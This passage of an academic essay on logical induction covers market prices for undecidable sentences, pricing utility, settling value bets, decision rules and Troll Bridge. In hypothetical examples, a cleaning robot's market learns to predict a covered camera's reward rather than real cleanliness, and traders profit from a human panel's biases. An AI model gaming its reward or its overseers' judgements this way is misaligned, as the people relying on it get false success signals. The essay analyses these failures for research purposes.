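But an efficient program can write out these sentences, and the axioms disprove all of them. For large *n*, the price of σ_n must therefore be close to zero by day *n*, by provability induction, and it stays there, by the companion theorem. The day in question is never earlier than day *n*, so the price on that day would have to be both near zero and above 95 cents. So the function *f* cannot exist for any logical inductor.

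The price of each theorem eventually rises above 95 cents, but no computable function of the theorem bounds how long this takes. A reasoner who waits for proofs has the same problem, since no computable function bounds the length of a theorem's shortest proof. Pricing every sentence at a dollar would avoid the wait, but the prices would no longer distinguish theorems from falsehoods.

### Sentences that the axioms never settle

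If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a sentence, its final price lies strictly between zero and a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. The proof uses the trader from the first section that spends a single dollar on ever cheaper shares and so exploits any price that falls towards zero.

The final price also has a floor and a ceiling that depend on how complicated the sentence is:

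$$C\cdot 2^{-\kappa(\varphi)} \;\le\; \text{final price of } \varphi \;\le\; 1 - C\cdot 2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$$

Here κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and *C* is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. A sentence that takes ten more bits to describe has a floor about a thousand times lower. Since the theorem gives no value for *C*, we can learn little from it about any particular sentence.

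A similar result covers theories with infinitely many axioms, such as standard set theory. For any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, the final probability that the first *n* axioms are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large *n* is. This would fail if the market gave each new axiom an independent 50% chance, because the probability that they were all true would then be zero. The guarantee means the axioms can be added later and the conditional probabilities will still be sensible. Solomonoff's mixture lacks this property for theories such as arithmetic. The final prices also match that mixture at predicting bit sequences, up to a constant factor.

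These limits allow a wide range of final prices, and the order of the traders on the list can affect which prices result. In the example of the infinite string of bits, 32 sentences each state one possibility for the first five bits. Their final prices add up to a dollar, so at least one of them, φ, ends up at about 3 cents or less. We can then put a new trader at the head of the list. It buys φ whenever the price is below 6 cents, with full orders at 5 cents or less, and stops when it has spent a dollar.

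If the final price were still below 5 cents, this trader would spend its whole dollar and own more than 16 shares. In the worlds where φ is true, it would gain more than 15 dollars. But the one-dollar copy of the first trader on the list can earn at most 12 dollars, so with the new list the final price has to be at least 5 cents. No proof will ever show which of the two prices was better, so the final price of an undecided sentence depends partly on an arbitrary choice in the program.

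We can't always compromise between two logical inductors by averaging their prices either, because the average may not be a logical inductor. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives a counterexample, in answer to a question from Sam Eisenstat. The first market prices a series of sentences, each of which says that its own price in that market today is below 50 cents, and the prices approach 50 cents. The second market includes slower and more powerful traders, which have time to compute the first market's prices, so it learns to price the true sentences near a dollar and the false ones near zero. The average is then about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one, and even a very simple trader can profit by buying the sentences priced near 75 cents and selling those priced near 25.

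### General rules

Gaifman also proposed that as a reasoner sees more and more instances of "for every *x*, ψ(*x*)" confirmed, its probability for the general claim should approach 1. A logical inductor violates this condition whenever the claim is true but unprovable, because non-dogmatism keeps the claim's final price below a dollar.

No better design could fix this. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both satisfy Gaifman's condition and be coherent in the limit. They cite a stronger result, which Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013, that even a very weak form of coherence leads to a contradiction if the reasoner must also avoid holding extreme beliefs without proof.

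The obstacle resembles the one to computing the final prices. If we had a device that could tell whether any given program ever stops, we could find the final price of any sentence to any accuracy, by checking whether the price will ever again move by more than some small amount. If the final prices were also coherent and every true general claim had a price of 1, we could use them to build a complete, consistent theory that contains all those claims. A stronger version of Gödel's theorem shows that no program can build such a theory, even with the device, so the final prices can't meet both conditions.

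For example, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the final price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is below a dollar. Yet for any computable function *f*, however fast-growing, the day-*n* price of "no proof of a contradiction has *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer" approaches a dollar as *n* grows. A reasoner who trusts every theory until someone finds a contradiction would also manage this, but the market also learns to put a low price on the consistency of inconsistent theories long before anyone finds the contradictions, provided an efficient program can list the theories.

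### Trust in later prices

Coherence over time means that a reasoner shouldn't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. If you think your probability for some claim tomorrow is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, it should be 70% today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors, called no expected net update. For an efficiently generated series of sentences φ_n, and later days *f*(*n*) such as 2*n* or 2^*n*,

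$$\text{price of } \varphi_n \text{ on day } n \;-\; \text{expected price of } \varphi_n \text{ on day } f(n) \;\longrightarrow\; 0$$

The market's expectation of φ_n's price on day *f*(*n*) comes from its current prices for sentences such as "φ_n will cost more than 30 cents on day *f*(*n*)".

A trader can lock in a profit if today's price of φ_n differs from the price the market expects it to have on day *f*(*n*). Suppose φ_n costs 40 cents today, but the market expects it to cost 60 cents on day *f*(*n*). The trader buys one share of φ_n for 40 cents and sells, for 60 cents, a bundle of shares that will be worth the price of φ_n on that day. On day *f*(*n*), it sells its share of φ_n at the actual price, which covers what it owes on the bundle, and it keeps the 20 cents whatever that price is.

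A related theorem, self-trust, concerns the market's probabilities conditional on its own future prices. For large *n*, the market gives φ_n a probability of at least about 95%, conditional on φ_n being priced above 95 cents on day *f*(*n*). This holds even if φ_n's price is low today.

The theorem needs an exception for self-referential sentences. Let φ_n say that the market's price for φ_n on day *f*(*n*) will be below 50 cents. If the price that day is 50 cents or more, φ_n is false and its probability should be close to zero, but the market gives it at least 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state self-trust with a soft threshold, which counts a future price just above the mark only partially. Given only that its later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the market assigns φ_n a probability of roughly 50%. It can defer to its later prices in general and still expect them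 to be wrong in paradoxical cases.

These theorems concern only the market's expectations about its own prices. They don't guarantee that a sentence's price will be closer to the truth next week than today, and like the other results they hold only for large *n*. An altered market would still satisfy them if, for a million days, it priced a sentence at 90 cents while assigning probability 1 to the price being 10 cents the next day.

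### What it costs to compute the prices

The paper's algorithm searches for prices by trying one list of fractions after another. Suppose the day's orders involve only ten sentences, and the program tries every price in whole cents. Each sentence has 101 possible prices, so there are about 10^20 lists. A computer that checked a billion lists a second could need 3,500 years to check them all, and for each list it might have to work out the firm's gain in up to 1,024 combinations of true and false. Each day there are more traders, their programs may run for longer, and the prices have to be more exact.

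A cleverer search might help, but a logical inductor can never be as fast as the traders it guards against. Suppose a program could compute the prices in polynomial time. An efficient trader could then run that program before writing its order and find out whether the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true. It could place a fixed order to buy the sentence if true and sell it if false. A fixed order doesn't vary with the price, so it satisfies the continuity requirement, and the trader gains about 50 cents or more each time. The market therefore has to take longer than polynomial time. A stricter time limit on traders would allow a faster market, but that market would ignore more patterns.

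Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. Besides the running time, they point out that it has no mechanism for selecting which sentences to work on, so someone who needs the probability of one particular sentence by tomorrow can't make it focus on that sentence.

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* implements the algorithm. After one update, its example program prices "the sky is blue" at 1 and "the sky is blue | the sky is green" at 0. If the vertical bar means "or", as it commonly does in Python, these prices are incoherent, which the theory permits on early days.

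No published version of logical induction seems to run in a practical amount of time yet, or to give useful guarantees for a fixed number of days. In September 2026, Levine still presented the original criterion, which is defined in terms of unlimited profits and polynomial-time traders, as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

### Is a guarantee in the limit worth having?

Any finite record of prices is compatible with the logical induction criterion, and every real reasoner stops after finitely many days. Taken literally, then, the criterion doesn't constrain the beliefs of any real person or machine, even one that runs for a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues concede part of this, writing that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm achieves goals that it meets only in the limit, or with errors that shrink slowly.

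The main defence is still that so many sensible properties follow from one condition about bets. Probability theory has similar support, and it is useful even though nobody can be perfectly coherent. Any method that met the same long-run standards for theorems and falsehoods would also lack a computable waiting time, which suggests that some of the weakness lies in mathematics itself.

This defence seems sound, but it supports the criterion more as a definition than as a source of advice. The proofs show that a reasoner can't go on making certain mistakes forever, but not which mistakes to correct first or how much to trust a particular price on a particular day. To learn that, we would have to look at a specific algorithm, and the known limits for the paper's own algorithm are extremely loose.

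Another approach starts from the arguments a reasoner has at hand. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies the informal reasoning that mathematicians use when they can't prove something. Mathematicians presume that quantities are independent until they notice a connection, and then revise the estimate. For example, about 7.2% of the numbers near a million are prime. If the primality of *n* and of *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But if *n* is an odd prime, *n* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 1.05%. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 0.79%, and corrections for larger primes bring it to about 0.69%.

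Each step gives a usable number, and we can see which argument changed it. In a logical inductor, the same pattern would have to affect prices through some trader's trades, after an unknown number of days. Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that turns such arguments into estimates, and they propose coherence conditions it should satisfy.

Nobody had such a procedure when they wrote, whereas logical inductors provably exist. The main problem they left open is whether any heuristic estimator can accept the arguments that seem valid without also accepting spurious ones. A simple version they tried was inadequate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) continues this work with a different approach, in which an estimation algorithm takes deductive arguments as input. It notes that few others have tried to formalise the rules behind such arguments.

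## Can such a market put a price on value?

A logical inductor can price any quantity that a formula defines, and an agent's utility, the number that measures how good things are by the agent's standards, could be such a quantity. The market would make the prices of different value claims consistent with one another. Making those prices correct is harder, because a trader earns money for being right only if something eventually shows that it was right.

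### From prices to expected values

Garrabrant and colleagues call a quantity a logically uncertain variable if the axioms prove that its formula picks out exactly one number. One of their examples is the number that is 1 if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) is true and 0 if it isn't. The axioms don't have to prove which number it is.

For a variable *X* between 0 and 1, the market's expectation on day *n* is an average of *n* prices:

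$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) \;=\; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{n}\cdot \bigl(\text{price of “}X > i/n\text{” on day } n\bigr)$$

Suppose that on day 5 the sentences "*X* is greater than 0", "greater than 0.2", "greater than 0.4", "greater than 0.6" and "greater than 0.8" cost 100, 90, 60, 30 and 10 cents. The average is 58 cents, so the market's expected value for *X* is 0.58. The number of thresholds grows by one each day, which the paper describes as a fairly arbitrary choice.

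An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1. The more obvious method, which multiplies each possible range of values by its probability and adds up the results, can go above 1 because an early market's prices may not yet reflect that *X* has only one value. If they gave 90% to "*X* is between 0.6 and 0.8" and another 90% to "*X* is between 0.8 and 1", the sum would be at least 1.26, even though *X* can't exceed 1.

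A trader can bet on *X* itself by buying a fraction of a share of each threshold sentence. With a hundred thresholds, it buys a hundredth of a share of each. In a world where *X* is 0.58, exactly 58 of those sentences are true, and the bundle is worth 58 cents.

These expectations behave much as they do in ordinary probability theory. Each one converges, and its limit is the average of *X* over all consistent worlds, weighted by the market's final probabilities. They also become linear. Suppose an agent's utility is provably 0.7 times its comfort plus 0.3 times the novelty of its day. If the market expects a comfort of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.9, it should expect a utility of 0.62. If it expected only 0.5, a trader could buy the utility bundle for 50 cents, sell the matching amounts of the other two for 62, and keep about 12 cents whatever the day was like. As with prices, such gaps provably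 shrink to zero along any series an efficient program can write out. The market's expectation of a variable also comes to match its forecast of what that expectation will be on a later day.

The definition extends easily to any variable with a known minimum and maximum. It doesn't cover a utility that can grow without limit.

### Pricing events instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that a rational agent needs expectations like these, but not a utility function in the usual sense. He rejects a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, utility is a function that assigns a number to each world, and a program can compute that function to any accuracy.

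Each part of this view is a strong requirement. If an agent cares about beauty but worlds consist of quarks, its utility function has to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Fixing the physical facts also leaves no uncertainty about what is good. And a program can read only finitely many facts about a world before it answers, so two worlds that differ only in facts it hasn't read must get nearly the same utility.

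The last requirement rules out some simple preferences. Suppose you gain 10 units of utility if you ever press a button, but lose 10 if you never do. We can write a world as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day you press. A program that computes your utility has to look for the 1. In the world 000000..., it searches forever, because no finite number of zeros shows that a 1 will never come.

Demski prefers an approach developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events. An event is anything the agent can think about, such as "I move to the coast", and there need not be any complete worlds at all, since we can always add detail to an event. The utilities have to fit together when we split an event *E* by some further question *A*:

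$$U(E) \;=\; \frac{U(E\wedge A)\,P(E\wedge A) + U(E\wedge \neg A)\,P(E\wedge \neg A)}{P(E)}$$

If moving to the coast is worth 0.9 when you find work there and 0.4 when you don't, and you think you have a 75% chance of finding work, the move has to be worth 0.775. Neither side of this equation is more basic, so you could also start with a feeling about the move as a whole and adjust your view of its parts.

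The button is easy to handle this way. Suppose you give a probability of 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Your expected utility is zero at the start. After one day without a press, the probability of never pressing is 2/3 and your expected utility is −3.3. After three such days, they are 8/9 and −7.8. Each update is simple arithmetic, although no program can compute the utility of every complete history. (An agent with these expectations would of course press the button at once.)

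A logical inductor can supply both the probabilities and the utilities. If *U* is a logically uncertain variable representing the agent's utility, the value of an event is the expectation of *U* conditional on that event, calculated from the market's conditional prices. Demski suggests that these expectations need not be perfectly coherent and, as in the market, must only not be too easy to exploit. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have even an approximate utility function, and easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

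One attraction is that the agent can change its mind about what things are made of without having to redefine its utility. It has prices for claims about chairs and people as well as claims about quarks, and traders can profit by finding connections between these claims.

In a critical review posted under the essay, the reviewer agrees that tying utility to physics is a real problem but considers the proposed solution incomplete. The reviewer argues that a full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how their values change with observation, and then prove something useful about the result. The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utilities, and points to a competing theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, that keeps utility functions but has a drawback of its own.

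The reviewer's counterexample is the most damaging point. Suppose we choose a program at random by tossing coins, and someone presses the button on day *n* if the program stops after *n* steps. This process is easy to simulate, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The expected utility here is as hard to compute as the utility function was.

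A logical inductor would produce an estimate every day, but the estimate would end up too high. Any true lower bound on the constant has a proof, because we can run programs until enough of them have stopped. The axioms can't prove upper bounds arbitrarily close to the constant, since a program could then compute the constant by listing proofs. So the axioms never rule out certain values above the constant, and the market gives those values some probability forever.

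Demski concedes a similar weakness. If waiting brings some benefit each day, an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing the button forever while believing it will eventually press it. Suppose the agent and its surroundings are a known program that never presses, but the axioms can't prove this. A theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues about programs that never stop implies that the price of "I press within the next million days" falls towards zero over time. But the price of "I press some day" stays above zero, because nothing ever refutes it. If that price settled at 90 cents, the agent would keep expecting 8 units of utility from a button it never presses.

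In reply to a reader, Demski later divided the argument into three claims. The first is that we can define beliefs on events, the second that we can define utility on events, and the third that uncomputable utilities then look less strange. The first two seem sound, and a market needs only those, since traders buy and sell sentences, not whole worlds. Logical induction supports the third claim less than Demski hopes, because the market's prices for uncomputable claims can be coherent and still wrong.

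### Bets on value that nothing settles

A market corrects prices in two ways, payment and arbitrage. Payment depends on settlement, the event that decides what a share is worth, but arbitrage needs only a logical relation between sentences. Take the sentences "*x* is better than *y*," "*y* is better than *z*," and "*z* is better than *x*." They can't all be true if "better" means having more utility. If each costs 80 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $2.40, owe at most $2 in any plausible world, and keep at least 40 cents. Trades like this will eventually remove circular preferences from the market's prices, even if nobody ever finds out which outcome is best.

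But arbitrage can't show which outcomes are good and which are bad. Suppose we add a symbol *U* for the agent's utility, with no axiom except that it is a number from 0 to 1. Every plausible world then has a mirror image in which *U* has the value 1 − *U*, which reverses the ranking of outcomes. An agent that priced *U* according to these mirror images would pass every consistency check that the original agent passes.

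The theorems about expectations divide in the same way. Convergence and linearity hold whether or not the axioms determine a variable's value. The theorem that the market's average error shrinks to zero requires that the axioms determine each value and that a program can compute it within a limited time.

We can see what happens without settlement by returning to the two traders from the worked example, using made-up numbers. Let φ be the sentence "outcome *x* is better than outcome *y*", and suppose that no proof or observation ever bears on it. Every day, trader 2, which values φ at 80 cents, and trader 3, which values it at 30 cents, place the same kind of order as in that example, with the same starting weights. Nobody else trades φ, and the prices are again exact.

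The price starts at 63.3 cents. Trader 2 buys a third of a share a day, which costs it 21.1 cents a day in the worlds where φ is false. Trader 3 sells two thirds of a share, which costs it 24.4 cents a day in the worlds where φ is true. Both kinds of world stay plausible forever, so both traders use up budget, each in the world that is worst for it. Their one-dollar copies drop out within a day of each other, and larger copies follow. This is the position after 30 days, with the gains and losses of each trader at full size:

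| | If φ is true | If φ is false | Starting weight left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 2 | gains $2.00 | loses $4.18 | 1/16 |
| Trader 3 | loses $7.09 | gains $16.73 | 1/128 |

The price has moved even though neither trader has been shown to be right. It first reaches 77.1 cents on day 27 and approaches 80 cents in the long run. At any price above 60 cents, trader 3's worst-case loss is larger than trader 2's by the difference between the price and 60 cents. Trader 3 therefore loses copies faster, the price rises, and the difference grows. As the price nears 80 cents, trader 2 hardly trades and so keeps what is left of its budget.

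Trader 2 wins only because it started with more weight. If we swap the two weights, the price starts at 46.7 cents and falls towards 30. As with other undecided sentences, the result depends on the order in which the traders are listed, so an arbitrary numbering could decide what the agent prefers.

It would also be hard to notice, because someone who saw only the prices could easily mistake it for learning. In the earlier run of true sentences, the price reached 77.1 cents on day 14. Here it reaches the same level about two weeks later, without any evidence.

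### Letting observed reward settle the bets

The simplest repair is to give the agent a reward signal and use it to settle the bets. At the end of each day, the deductive process would list that day's reward as a new fact. Bets would then settle quickly, and if the rewards came from a process that an efficient program could check in time, the theorem about average errors would apply.

The drawback of this repair is that traders are paid for predicting the reward, which may differ from the value it is supposed to measure. Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a camera that detects whether the floor is clean, and someone has hung a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera. The floor is clean on three evenings in ten, but the camera reports a clean floor every time. If the camera settles bets on "the floor is clean tonight", trader 3, whose valuation of 30 cents is right, loses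 one copy after another. The prices follow the same path as in the earlier run of true sentences.

A better camera helps only until someone finds another way to fool it. If the market also prices the effect of the robot's own actions, the most successful traders will include those that account for how much reward the robot gets when the camera is covered.

Demski points out that a utility defined on worlds can depend on more than the agent observes, and that standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward signal, doesn't allow for this. A utility defined on events has the same advantage. We could keep *U* as a separate variable and treat the reward as evidence about it, for example with an axiom that the reward equals *U* unless something blocks the camera. But then somebody has to list all the exceptions. If the axiom leaves one out, the market can end up with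 a proof of something false about value, and traders can earn money from it.

### Letting people settle the bets

People can judge things that no sensor can measure, such as whether a kind lie was better than the truth. A panel could compare outcomes, and the deductive process could list each verdict as if it were a theorem.

Panels sometimes change their minds, but a deductive process never withdraws a sentence. If the panel finds on Monday that *x* is better than *y* and on Friday that it isn't, the process has listed both a sentence and its negation, and no world is plausible any more. Whether a trader exploits the market depends only on the trader's net worth in plausible worlds. From Friday on there are none, so no trader's gains can grow without limit, and every computable sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion.

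We can avoid the contradiction by listing sentences about what the panel said, such as "on Monday the panel judged *x* better", which stay true even if the panel later changes its mind. But bets on such sentences reward traders for predicting the panel. If the panel is more generous after lunch, or prefers whatever it hears described first, a trader that predicts this will make money, and the prices will include the bias. The panel now has the same role as the camera, although it can notice some tricks that a camera can't.

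People also have time for only a few verdicts. A trader that pays 50 cents for a share in each of a thousand comparisons, of which the panel judges one, has $499.50 tied up in the rest. The copy with a large enough budget for this has a vanishingly small weight. The trader can avoid this problem with bets that are called off if there is no verdict. For instance, it can buy a share of "the panel judges this pair and prefers *x*" and sell half a share of "the panel judges this pair". If the panel never judges the pair, both are worthless and the trader owes nothing. These bets work as long as the market learns in time which pairs the panel has skipped. Even then, they only give the probability that the panel prefers *x* if it judges the pair. If the panel mostly picks easy pairs, we learn little about the others.

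### Feedback that people can take back

Both repairs treat some piece of feedback as final. *Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020) describes Richard Jeffrey's older philosophy, in which nothing an agent learns has to be final. In the standard Bayesian account, an agent changes its beliefs only by observing something, and it becomes certain of whatever it observes. Jeffrey thought observations are rarely certain. If you see a cloth in dim light, you may become 80% confident that it is red without being able to name any fact you now know for sure.

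Jeffrey's rule for such cases takes a weighted average of what you would believe if the evidence *e* were true and what you would believe if it were false:

$$P_{\text{new}}(h) \;=\; q\,P(h\mid e) + (1-q)\,P(h\mid \neg e)$$

Here *q* is the new probability of *e*. If you would be 90% likely to buy the cloth if it were red and 20% likely if it weren't, you should now be 76% likely to buy it.

A drawback of the rule is that the result can depend on the order of the evidence. In Demski's example, two claims each start at 50% and tend to be true together. There is a 30% chance that both are true and a 30% chance that both are false. If we raise the second claim to 60% and then raise the first to 60%, the second ends up at 61.5%. If we raise them in the opposite order, the first ends up higher. For judgements about value, this would give some people more influence just because of when they spoke.

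A related method, called virtual evidence, avoids this by recording only how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. In Demski's example, you want to know whether an ancient artefact came from Earth or from aliens, and your own odds are 3 to 1 for Earth. A metallurgist's tests favour Earth by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's reading of the style favours aliens by 2 to 1. If the two opinions are independent, you multiply the odds to get 3 × 4 to 1 × 2, or 6 to 1 for Earth. Because you are multiplying, it doesn't matter which opinion you take first.

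The same arithmetic works for a panel that compares outcomes. A verdict of 4 to 1 for *x* raises the probability that *x* is better from 50% to 80%. If the panel later reverses itself with an equally strong verdict for *y*, the probability returns to 50%. A Bayesian who had treated the first verdict as certain could never revise it.

An agent that changes its beliefs this freely still mustn't be exploitable. Like a logical inductor, it can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, and they have to settle down eventually. A Bayesian with too few hypotheses can fail to settle down, as Demski shows with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two hypotheses, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. The same would happen with an evenly divided panel and an agent that considers only "they prefer *x* two times in three" and "they prefer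 *y* two times in three". Whenever the verdicts are level, the next one raises the agent's credence in one of the hypotheses from 50% to 67%, and this goes on forever. A logical inductor can't do this, because its prices always converge.

The definition of a logical inductor doesn't allow for evidence that is only 80% certain, since the deductive process lists its sentences as certain. A judgement could instead enter through a trader that reads the panel's verdicts and buys φ when they favour *x*. If the panel changes its mind, this trader sells its shares and recovers most of its budget. But if the panel stands by its verdict, the trader keeps its shares, and the Budgeter counts their whole cost as a loss in the worlds where φ is false. Over time, firm verdicts would use up more of the trader's budget than retracted ones, when we would want the opposite.

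We could change the Budgeter to measure losses by the panel's current odds instead of by the worst plausible world. That would free the budget, but the existence proof relies on the firm's losses having a fixed limit in every plausible world, so we would need a new proof.

Two unexploitable agents may also disagree forever. Demski expects them to agree where good feedback is available, but elsewhere each may be rational by this standard and never trust the other. An agent trusts its own future beliefs only if they come from a process it regards as sound. It wouldn't trust the beliefs it would have after taking a pill that scrambled them. Demski admits that people can't say exactly which changes in their thinking count as reflection and which as disruption. A market that took in revisable feedback would need a rule for telling them apart, because a panel may issue the same verdicts whether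 it has been persuaded or manipulated.

Demski's *Learning Normativity* tries to let the agent learn that rule too. In a review written with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy distinguishes this aim from both learning human values and imitating human behaviour. It is closer to how children learn correct speech despite hearing plenty of mistakes, and although no grammar book, collection of texts or single speaker has the final say. People would correct the agent's actions, how it interprets corrections, how it learns to interpret them, and so on. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski connects this to the lack of any perfect measure of success for an agent to optimise, since strong optimisation worsens the errors in an imperfect measure.

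This would address the covered camera directly, because a person could tell the agent that treating the camera's picture as the goal was bad reasoning, even though it predicted every reward correctly. But it requires people to judge ever more abstract questions well, and they are probably less reliable about those than about floors. Nobody can give feedback at infinitely many levels, so the agent has to apply what it learns at one level to the others. In a market, corrections to the method would also be claims that traders bet on, and those bets would need settling too.

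## What changes when the agent acts on the prices?

A logical inductor's guarantee concerns what an agent believes, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't make decisions. If we add a rule that turns prices into choices, the prices influence the events they are meant to forecast, and a wrong price can keep the agent from the experience that would correct it.

### Choosing by conditional prices

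The simplest rule uses the expected utilities from the last section. For each possible action, the agent calculates its expected utility conditional on the sentence "I take this action today", then takes the action for which this is highest. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory because the agent treats its action as evidence about what will happen.

Suppose the agent eats out every evening at one of two restaurants. The familiar one gives it a utility of 0.5. The new one would give it 0.9, but the agent has never tried it, and the market's expected utility conditional on going there is only 0.2. So the agent goes to the familiar restaurant. This voids all bets on the new one's utility conditional on the agent going there, like the earlier bets on pairs that a panel never judged. A trader that bet on 0.2 and a trader that bet on 0.9 both get their money back. The same thing happens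 the next evening, so no trader profits from correcting the price, and it can stay wrong forever.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer credit Garrabrant with pointing out this kind of obstacle to basing decisions on a logical inductor (*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, 2023). The usual illustration is a choice between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. One trader starts with most of the weight, keeps the expected value of taking the ten close to zero, and bets accurately on the five. The agent therefore takes the five every day, which voids the trader's bets on the ten. Since its bets on the five are right, the trader never loses money.

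*passing troll bridge* points out a gap in this illustration. Suppose the deductive process lists "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars" before the agent chooses. A trader that bets on this sentence can't lose in any plausible world, so the Budgeter doesn't limit its orders, and the trader can outweigh the one that holds the price down. *passing troll bridge* conjectures that a suitable order of proofs could make any logical inductor settle on either note. This doesn't apply to the restaurants, where no proof tells the agent in advance how good the food is.

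### What forced exploration costs

The usual fix is to make the agent try each action occasionally, whatever it expects. It could do this at random, or it could take an action whenever the market's price for "I take this action" drops below some small threshold. Bets on the new restaurant then settle from time to time, its expected value rises towards 0.9, and the agent starts going there nearly every evening.

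An agent that explores this way also tries actions it should never try even once. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) gives the example of a button that destroys the world. If the agent makes one choice a day, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of pressing the button each time, it has about a 97% chance of pressing it within ten years.

Exploring an action can also have different consequences from choosing it. Suppose the agent receives the note it takes, plus 100 dollars multiplied by that day's price for "I take the five". An agent that reliably takes the five gets about 105 dollars a day. When it explores by taking the ten, the market hasn't predicted this, so the price is still close to 1 and the agent gets about 110. It therefore comes to take the ten almost every day. The price of "I take the five" then drops close to zero, and the agent ends up with about 10 dollars a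 day. Its exploration had only measured the payoff from taking the ten while that price was high.

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An exploring agent learns to defect against an opponent that tries to predict and copy it, because the opponent fails to predict the agent's exploratory defections.

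### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a more disturbing failure, which Sam Eisenstat discovered. An agent wants to cross a bridge that a troll guards. Crossing safely is worth 10, and going through the stream instead is worth 0. The troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason".

In the main version, the agent takes the action with the highest conditional expectation, unless it gives some action a probability of zero, in which case it takes that action at once. Demski calls this exception the chicken rule. The agent needs some such rule because the conditional expectation of an action with probability zero is undefined. The rule also stops the agent from proving in advance what it will do. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A consistent reasoner should never cross for that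 reason, so it seems the agent could just cross and collect its 10.

The argument that the agent won't cross uses Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a theory such as Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. Let S be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better, so the chicken rule must have applied.
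3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, which makes S true.

So if S is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. It then takes the stream.

The agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit. Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent is exploring, because a similar argument applies. Demski claims that an exploring agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, then find the proof and stop crossing. *Troll Bridge* omits the proof of this claim.

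One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane. An agent that acts only on proofs would not cross unless it had proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own logic consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. Demski grants that this argument has some force for such an agent. But a probabilistic agent can take a calculated risk, so its certainty that crossing would be a disaster looks circular.

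Demski compares the agent to a chess player who could sacrifice her queen to force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only weak players give up their queen and that a weak player would bungle the next three moves, so she decides against it. In later discussion, Demski conceded that a dumb-looking move can be real evidence that you are playing badly, as long as you have some independent reason to think the move is dumb.

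Another reader replied that the inference is correct for an observer who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge, but wrong for the agent while it is deciding. This seems the best short diagnosis, though it leaves open what the agent should reason from instead.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* sketches an answer in which the agent keeps two expectations for each action, one conditional and one "counterfactual", and chooses by the counterfactual one. Demski argues that a bookie can make a Dutch book against any agent whose two expectations differ, so they should be equal in fact, though they need not be equal in every hypothetical case. In step 1, a proof of S would lower the conditional expectation for crossing, while the counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked best, and the troll would leave the bridge alone.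 Step 2 therefore fails, so the argument doesn't prove S, and both expectations can stay at 10.

Demski would also replace forced exploration with experiments that the agent chooses for the information they would provide, so that it could avoid pressing dangerous buttons. These requirements are promising, but Demski had not yet found rules that would meet them for the counterfactual figures.

### A trader that keeps the agent crossing

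The argument from Löb's theorem works only if a proof of S would stop the agent from crossing. *passing troll bridge* finds that this appears to happen in a logical inductor, through the same gap in the budgets as with the ten-dollar note. Once the deductive process lists S, a trader that bets on S can outweigh any trader that favours crossing.

The post closes this gap by also limiting how many shares a trader can move at a time. In its version of the problem, crossing is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5, and an explosion is worth 0. It adds an "enforcer", a trader with a large starting budget that buys "the crossing succeeds" (void if the agent doesn't try) whenever the price drops below 51 cents, and commits its whole budget by the time the price falls to 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer has enough money, crossing looks better than staying and the agent keeps crossing. The enforcer also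 profits from each safe crossing, because it paid about 50 cents for shares that turn out to be worth a dollar. Traders who bet against it profit only when the agent is exploring.

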